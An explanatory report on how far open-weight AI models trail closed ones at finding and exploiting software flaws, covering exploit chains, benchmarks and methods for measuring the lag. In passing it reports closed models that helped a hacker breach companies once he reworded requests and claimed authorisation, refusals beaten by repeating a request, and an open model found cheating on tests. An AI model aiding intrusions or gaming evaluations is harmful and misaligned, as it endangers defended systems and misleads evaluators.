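# The Lag Between Frontier and Open-Weight AI Models in Finding and Exploiting Software Vulnerabilities

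## Open-weight models, closed models and the steps from a bug to an intrusion

Some large language models, the general-purpose AI systems that answer questions and write software, can also read a program's source code, find flaws that an attacker could use, and write the attack. Since 2023 the best models at this have been closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers access through its own service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have reached the same level some months later. The capability lag is the time from the release of a closed model to the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well. The frontier is the best performance that any tested model has reached by a given date.

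The lag matters most to people who defend computer systems. While only closed models have a capability, their developers can give it to defenders first and watch for abuse. Once a downloadable model has it, attackers can use it with nobody watching. The time defenders can use before then is their head start. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

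### Open-weight and closed models

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, takes up 865 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). That fits on a cheap external drive, though running the model takes far more expensive equipment.

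Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies: Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes GLM, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and DeepSeek makes the DeepSeek models. News reports often loosely call these models "open-source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Almost no model near the frontier meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. The difference hardly matters for security, because an attacker needs only the weights.

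To prevent misuse, a closed model's developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run automatic filters (classifiers) on its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, ban users, or withdraw the model. All of these except refusal training depend on the model running on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a model that users download and run themselves. A downloaded model still tends to refuse harmful requests because that tendency is in its weights, but further training can reverse it, often easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), but repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply.

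A developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. The download page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. All of these copies would still work if Z.ai deleted the page. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai conceded, when it announced the model, that it cannot control how people modify or use the weights once they are public.

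Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Over more than a thousand sessions, the models flagged ten policy violations in total, and each time the hacker got past the objection by rewording the request and insisting that the work was authorised. But a developer that notices such misuse of its closed model can close the customer's account and tighten its filters, whereas people can run an open-weight model without an account with its publisher.

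Open weights also have large benefits, including some for security. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a special task, and rely on it to stay the same, because no supplier can alter or retire it. Some kinds of safety research need access to the weights. Mozilla's examples of the benefits include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and a model small enough to diagnose cassava disease on a farmer's phone without a signal. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. When Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails on American frontier models hindered the work,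 so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios.

### From a bug to an intrusion

Suppose a hospital server runs a program called PhotoBox to make thumbnails of uploaded pictures. Each picture file contains a caption and, near the start of the file, a number giving the caption's length. PhotoBox reserves 200 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in that number of bytes without checking whether they fit. A file with a 5,000-byte caption therefore makes PhotoBox overwrite whatever is next in memory. This is a memory-safety bug. Operating systems and browsers have many places where such bugs can occur because they are written largely in C and C++, which leave this kind of check to the programmer.

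Vulnerability discovery means noticing the mistake and showing that it has consequences. A person or a model reads the code, suspects that a check is missing, makes a file with an overlong caption and sees PhotoBox crash. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers do this with Claude. They put the target program in a container with no internet connection and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model alternates between reading code and running the program until it reports a bug with steps to reproduce it or reports that it found none. Memory-safety bugs suit this method because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program accesses memory outside its bounds, so real bugs are easy to tell from imagined ones. The researchers sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found,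 and all were genuine.

Triage means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. For the PhotoBox bug, this involves checking whether the bug exists in the version that hospitals run, whether a stranger can upload a picture or only a logged-in nurse can, and whether somebody has already reported the same line of code. Carlini and colleagues gave each report to another copy of the model and asked whether it was real and interesting, then had human specialists check the most severe cases before sending anything to the software's maintainers.

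So far the attacker can only make a thumbnail server crash. Exploit development turns the flaw into a working attack. The attacker has to control what lands in the neighbouring memory, so that PhotoBox carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing. Modern systems make this harder by randomising where code and data sit in memory, and by confining risky programs to a sandbox, a restricted area that cuts them off from the rest of the machine. An exploit may need a further flaw to get past each of these defences. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities together. Many bugs never become working exploits. The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of place, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that it would be easy to exploit.

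With a working exploit, the attacker can run commands on one hospital server, probably with few privileges. Intrusion is everything the attacker does from there to reach a goal such as the patient records, including looking for stored passwords, gaining higher privileges, moving from machine to machine and avoiding alarms. Stolen credentials can replace an exploit at any point, including the initial break-in. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point that in real campaigns, choosing targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection also take time and resources.

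The bug is a zero-day as long as the makers of PhotoBox don't know about it. Once they disclose or fix it, it becomes an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every server that hasn't installed the fix. In one respect it is now more dangerous, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, see the added length check, and skip the discovery step. The patch gap is the time between when a fix appears in the source code and when it reaches users' machines. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median gap was 19 days, which is fast by the industry's standards. Such gaps used to be tolerable because exploits took a long time to develop. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took attackers a month or more to exploit.

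### Exercises that test these skills

Researchers test a model's hacking ability with exercises because they cannot let it attack real organisations. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or machine. Producing the string is evidence of having broken in. The format comes from competitions between people, and it suits AI models because a computer can check the answer. Xiao and colleagues applied the same principle to real software. Their grader accepted an exploit only if it read a random secret from a file that Firefox's JavaScript sandbox cannot reach, and failed to do so on the patched version. The second condition guards against exploits that use a different bug from the one being tested.

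A CTF challenge usually isolates one skill, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a chain of steps, as in an intrusion. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Range results are harder to interpret than CTF results. When a model stalls at step 11, the cause may be a gap in its security knowledge, or it may have failed to keep track of a long task. The ranges also have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-defended company.

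### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, the company gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, according to its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By the time of the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

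Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because it could exploit bugs as well as find them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn a vulnerability into a complete attack. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, all of which other developers are also pursuing. Anthropic therefore expected similar capabilities to spread before long, and it meant the restriction to give defenders time to start on the most important systems.

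The effect of such a restriction depends on how soon somebody publishes an equivalent model. Until April 2026 the lag had been mostly a statistic about AI progress, but it then became a deadline for more than 50 organisations. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, written on the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction necessary. By late June Uren considered the argument over it pointless, because open-weight models were already useful to skilled attackers and keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". Uren's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. The open-weight model Uren discusses, Kimi K2.5, was weaker than its closed contemporaries at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

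Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In June it released the same model as Claude Fable 5, which is open to everyone but blocks security work that could serve attack as well as defence, and as Claude Mythos 5, which is limited to vetted organisations and does not block that work. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without interacting with the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the whole effort gave defenders "a window of time". Since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

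### Models and release dates

An open-weight model has two release dates. The developer first announces the model, usually opening its own paid service, and later publishes the weights. Between the two dates, the developer can still filter requests and ban users, as with a closed model, so the second date is the one that matters for attackers.

In the spring of 2026, developers usually released a model's weights on the day they announced it. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported both events together, DeepSeek (2026) had the weights of V4-Pro up on the day it announced the model, and SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* dates the download page for GLM-5.2 to its launch day. Since July, developers have tended to release the weights later. The weights of Kimi K3 came eleven days after the announcement, based on the announcement date in Beijing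 Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) and the report of the weights' release in Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing. DeepSeek's August update reached paying users first, and Willison (2026) added a note to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* when the weights were released.

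Some dates conflict. Z.ai's release log, *New Released*, lists GLM-5.3 under 18 August, four days after the company announced it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the release date as 23 October, while *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives 24 October, because it was already the 24th in Beijing. Moonshot had not yet published the weights then, but by 3 December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the model as open-weight. The exact dates for Fable 5 and its successor come from an unofficial site, mythos.one, and its guide *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

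| Developer | Model | Announced | Weights published | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Late November 2025 | No | Uren |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No | AISI |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (restricted) | No | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | No | mythos.one |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | mythos.one |
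| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Mid-December 2025 | No | Uren |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No | AISI |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Due about 28 August 2026; since published | Axios |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Late January 2026 | Late January 2026 | Uren |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | CnTechPost |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Beijing Municipal Government; Lv |
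| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Later; by 3 December 2026 | Constantin; AsiaOne; Raschka |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek; Willison |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 12 August 2026 | Soon after | Willison |

Closed models can also have more than one starting date, and Mythos Preview is hard to date. Many of Anthropic's partners had used it for several weeks before 7 April. It was never released to the general public, and the successor released to the public in June blocks the work that made Mythos Preview notable.

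## How a capability lag in months is calculated

Calculating a lag takes a score for every model and the date on which each developer released it. Let F(t) be the best score that any closed model released by date t has reached. F rises in steps, because developers release models on particular days, and it never falls. If an open-weight model comes out on date s and scores x, then:

lag = s − T(x), where T(x) is the first date on which F reached x

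Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closed frontier scores 40 on 1 January, 50 on 1 April and 70 on 1 July, and that an open model released on 1 August scores 55. The July model was the first closed model to score at least 55, so the formula taken literally gives a lag of one month. That seems too short, since the July model beats the open one by 15 points. The newest closed model that the open one has matched or beaten is April's, which is four months old. Because the frontier rises in steps, these scores show only that the lag is between one and four months.

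To get a single figure, an evaluator can assume that the closed frontier improved steadily between releases. A score of 55 is a quarter of the way from 50 to 70, and a quarter of the 91 days from 1 April to 1 July is about 23 days, so the frontier would have passed 55 around 24 April. From then to 1 August is 99 days, or about 3.3 months. This interpolation removes some of the effect of chance in release dates, but the steady progress it assumes was not observed.

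The July model's score of 70 only sets the lower end of the range. No open model has reached 70 yet, so nobody knows how long that lead will last. A lag calculated in August measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have just reached. The next lag can be longer if closed developers have recently made a large jump. AISI gave this warning about its own estimate of about four months on short tasks, which did not test whether open models could repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

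A lag also grows until a better open model is released. If no open model better than the invented one appears by 1 October, the lag is then about 5.3 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes this waiting time by averaging the lags for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, whereas AISI calculated the lag on the day of an open model's release.

### Matching success rates on fixed tasks

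The simplest score is the share of tasks a model solves. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and compared the average success rates. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. Models with the same average can still differ, since one may solve every easy task while another solves fewer easy ones and some hard ones. AISI therefore also compared the models within each of its four difficulty levels, and GLM-5.2 matched the other two in all of them.

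This method needs few assumptions, but it requires giving every model the same test. AISI now has 96 tasks for this kind of test but used only 70 of them so that it could include older models.

### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software engineering, and Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to five security benchmarks. The evaluator first estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then runs the model on all of them and fits a logistic regression:

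P(success) = σ(a − b × log₂ h), where h is the human time and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The 50% horizon is the task length h at which the curve passes through one half, so log₂ h = a/b, where a and b are the numbers that describe the model. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour, whose odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, would solve half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. It would also solve 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

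If the frontier horizon doubles every d months, the lag is d × log₂(frontier horizon / open horizon). Peters found a doubling time of about five months and a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. On that trend, an open model with a three-minute horizon would have been five months behind.

The human times are the weak point of the calculation. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) acknowledges that its times, which ranged from half a second to 25 hours, were estimates, and that each model had only one try at each task. If an evaluator mistakenly doubled every human time, all horizons would double, but their ratio and the lag would stay the same. If the estimates were too high only for long tasks, however, they would exaggerate the gap between a model that can do long tasks and one that can't.

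### Item response models

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses it to combine benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

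pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points lower has odds of 0.1 to 1, which is a chance of 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. The same gap lowers a 90% chance to 47%. A 100-point gap lowers a 50% chance to 36%.

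The method can place models on one scale even when they have been run on different tests. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only some of the hacking challenges in its CTF-Archive benchmark and used the fitted statistical model to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

But the method assumes that one number describes a model's ability, so that a stronger model has a better chance on every task. CAISI's own results contradict this assumption. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the CTF-Archive challenges, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available flags and GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%. The choice of leading model and the date when the frontier reached a given score therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind go into the scale.

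Epoch AI combines benchmarks in a similar way in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a logistic curve with its own steepness to each benchmark, because on some benchmarks a small gain in ability raises a model's score from low to nearly perfect. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a security version, the Cyber-ECI, built from about fifteen benchmarks. Some of them contain impossible tasks, so Epoch estimated the highest achievable score. For ExploitGym, a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, it used 65%, because the benchmark's developers thought that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the attack the task demands.

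The lag in months depends heavily on how a gap in index points is converted into time. Epoch AI found that the best open models of early 2026 trailed the frontier by 8 points on the general ECI. It put the lag at four months, counting an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. The lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. Dividing the 8 points by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI put at 14 points a year, gives about seven months. The four-month figure is the most generous to open models because it counts them as caught up unless they are clearly worse.

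The choice of index makes a difference of similar size. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months before it, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another general score. On CAISI's general scale, GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2, which was six months old. *how far do open weights trail the frontier* redraws a chart of the lag over time, using the ECI in place of the Artificial Analysis index. In the original chart, the lag collapses at the end, and the new curve looks clearly different.

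### Token budgets, harnesses and refusals

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and the number of tokens that evaluators allow per task can greatly change a model's score. When Lyptus Research, which measures time horizons for hacking, raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *ai offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus measured. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so part of the rise probably comes from giving it a second attempt.

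Giving the closed model a larger budget than the open one makes the lag look longer. Equal budgets can make it look too short if closed models make better use of long runs, because a tight limit then hides part of their lead. AISI checked for this by raising its limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task and using all 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models. The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts on different models. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a comparison at equal spending would allow the open model many more attempts.

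The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. A model does worse in a harness that doesn't suit it, so an evaluator who tunes the setup only for closed models will overstate the lag. The prompt alone can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks its results slightly understate their abilities.

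Hosting can bias the result in the same direction. To keep test questions secret, an evaluator may avoid the developer's own service and rent the open model from another company, whose copy sometimes performs slightly worse because of bugs. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and checked for such faults by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark results.

A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, however capable it is. If evaluators test closed models as the public gets them, with filters on, the closed frontier looks weaker and the lag shorter. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters but left the trained refusals in both open and closed models. This can understate an open model's capability, since an attacker can remove those refusals. The effect was small for GLM-5.2, which refused nothing in a separate check on ten exploit tasks.

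Undetected cheating by the open model has the opposite effect, because it raises x without any corresponding skill and so shortens the lag. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the security firm Irregular had found the model violating instructions in its tests.

### Public and private benchmarks

Questions from a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train the model on very similar tasks to raise its score. Either makes the model look more capable than it is on new problems. If this happens more often with open-weight models than with closed ones, public benchmarks understate the lag.

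A comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, none of them specifically about security, suggests that the effect is large. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. In the invented example, the April model was the first closed model past 45 and 50, the July model was the first past 55, and the open model passed all three in August. The thresholds at 45 and 50 involve the same two models, so they count once, as four months, while the threshold at 55 counts as one month. The 17 benchmarks yielded about 110 such measurements.

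Some of the difference probably has other causes. The private benchmarks cover different subjects from the public ones, and they include all the reasoning tests, where the gap was largest. The problem with rented copies of open models mostly affects private tests. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look better than they are. Still, Epoch also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and suspects that their developers focus more on public ones.

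GLM-5.2's results in programming fit this explanation. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, exactly two months before GLM-5.2, so the lag behind Anthropic's models would be two months at most. But on a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

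Both of CAISI's current security benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, are public, so its finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 at hacking may overstate GLM-5.2's relative ability. Simply doubling the lag would be wrong, though, because the evidence for a factor of about two comes from mathematics, science, coding and puzzles, and nobody has shown that open-weight developers target hacking benchmarks to the same degree.

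### Saturated tests and small samples

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can then no longer measure further progress by the leader, so an open model that also scores near the maximum appears to have caught up even if it is still behind. Saturation made GPT-5.5 look about as good as Mythos Preview on many early security comparisons, and the difference became visible only on harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. If a benchmark is so hard that every older model scores near zero, the ranking of those models is mostly noise. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that measuring all models, old and new, with one set of benchmarks is a mistake. Item response models help by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but only if enough models have been tested on both.

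Small samples make the result less precise. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on 285 CTF-Archive challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points. With 70 challenges, the standard error would be about 5.8 points. AISI's hardest level has eight tasks, so a model that always solves one more of them gains 12.5 points.

The effect of such an error on the lag depends on how fast the frontier was improving. In the invented example, the frontier gained 20 points between April and July. If the open model's true score is 60, five points higher than measured, its lag is about three weeks shorter. The frontier gained only 10 points between January and April, so a five-point error in that period would change the lag by a month and a half. For the real Cyber-ECI, Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months.

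Random error also tends to lengthen the measured lag slightly. The frontier is the highest of many noisy scores, and the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass a threshold early by luck.

### Reference models and dates

An evaluator who has not tested the first closed model to reach a level will start counting too late and get a lag that is too short. Missing the first open model to reach it makes the lag too long. Even with complete data, people can disagree about which closed model an open one has matched. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete exploits on their own. GLM-5.3 was announced on 14 August, 4.2 months after Mythos Preview was announced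 on 7 April. But models that share an ability can differ in how often they succeed. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3's score on the Cyber-ECI matched the level of the closed frontier 6 to 7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview.

Evaluators also tested two versions of Mythos Preview, first an early one that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and later the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Using the early version as the frontier makes open models look closer to it.

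The lag is understated if the count ends when an open model is announced rather than when its weights are released. For GLM-5.3, the two-week delay that Axios reported would increase the lag behind Mythos Preview from 4.2 months to 4.7. AISI avoided this problem with Kimi K3 by planning its tests for after the weights were released.

The start date is harder to choose, because closed developers have working models before they release them and never release some of them. A lag counted from public release therefore understates how far open-weight developers are behind in the technology itself. But if the lag is meant to measure defenders' head start, the relevant start date is the day defenders get access, because a model that only its developer can use is of little help to anyone defending a hospital's servers.

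## Measured lags from 2023 to December 2026

In 2023 closed models had little security ability for open-weight models to match. AISI sorts its short security tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, and that year even the best closed models mostly failed at apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years in the field. By 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model had completed an expert-level task, which typically requires ten years or more. A model six months behind the frontier was therefore of little use to an attacker in 2023 but more useful in 2025.

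The best-known early comparison of closed and open models is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, published in April 2024 by Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois. They gave ten language models 15 already disclosed software vulnerabilities, along with the public description of each. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while the open-weight models exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%.

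Thirteen months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, these open models were still far behind it. It's hard to estimate the lag more precisely from their scores of zero, because a model that completes most of an exploit scores the same as one that cannot begin. GPT-3.5, a closed model from 2022, also scored zero.

### The open models of 2025

By 2025 open-weight models were scoring well above zero. CAISI tested several of them and two closed models on the same two security benchmarks. In CVE-Bench a model has to exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models, including DeepSeek V3.1, at the end of September 2025 and added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November. The scores are percentages.

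| Model | Released | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |

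These scores give only a lower limit on the lag because the table includes just two closed models. Kimi K2 Thinking came out five and a half months after Opus 4 and scored below it on both benchmarks. An earlier closed model may also have passed Kimi's level, so the lag was at least five and a half months. The same reasoning gives a lag of at least three months for DeepSeek V3.1.

This reasoning doesn't work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It beat Opus 4 on Cybench, and the only model in the table with a higher score is GPT-5, which came out two days later. The table probably omits a closed model that was already ahead of gpt-oss, perhaps OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so it doesn't show that an open-weight model led the field for those two days. On CVE-Bench, gpt-oss was far behind Opus 4.

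AISI had a fuller set of closed models to compare against. In internal tests, it found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The claim that the lag narrowed in 2026 depends largely on that range, but AISI has not published the scores behind it. CAISI's scores are at least compatible with the range.

### Lyptus and CAISI in 2026

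Lyptus Research measured the lag by time horizon, the length of tasks a model can handle, and found that GLM-5, Z.ai's February 2026 model, was 5.7 months behind the frontier. Lyptus also found that the frontier horizon doubled every 5.7 months, the same figure by coincidence. On that trend, a model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks half as long as the frontier can.

The token budget can matter more than that factor of two. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon, for example, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours with the larger limit. The 5.7 months is therefore best read as the lag at one particular budget. At a higher budget, the lag could be longer if closed models make better use of the extra tokens, or shorter if GLM-5 does.

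In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. It rated the model's hacking ability as equal to that of Opus 4.6, released in early February, which makes the lag a little over four months. CAISI based the comparison on its item response scale, which combines ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The last two are older benchmarks that let CAISI compare GLM-5.2 with models it tested in 2025.

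ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes it, then has up to 300 messages to write the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags mark its progress, from reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. On CTF-Archive, where each model had a limit of one million tokens (with input tokens counted at a reduced rate), GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the challenges and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%.

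Those were large deficits against two models that anyone could already use, though only with filters on. So "four months behind" meant that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as of February, but frontier models had improved a lot in the spring.

CAISI also draws its frontiers by country, comparing the best American models with the best Chinese ones. This gives the same answer as comparing closed models with open ones only while America's best models are closed and China's best are open, as was the case with GLM-5.2. But Alibaba and other Chinese developers also make closed models, and if one of those took the lead in China, CAISI's chart would no longer show an open-weight lag.

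### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI published its first public estimate the same month. The study covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

AISI's short tasks included 18 that a technically minded non-expert could do, 25 at apprentice level, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for experts. They cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, attacks on websites, and cryptography. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these tasks, and CAISI found the same match on different tasks. That agreement makes it less likely that the four-month lag is due to the choice of benchmark.

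AISI found DeepSeek-V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, uses the same results to place DeepSeek somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. If that is right, DeepSeek's lag could be anywhere from 5 to 8.5 months.

The other half of the study used The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps. AISI ran each model ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled and Opus 4.6 continued. On average, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older.

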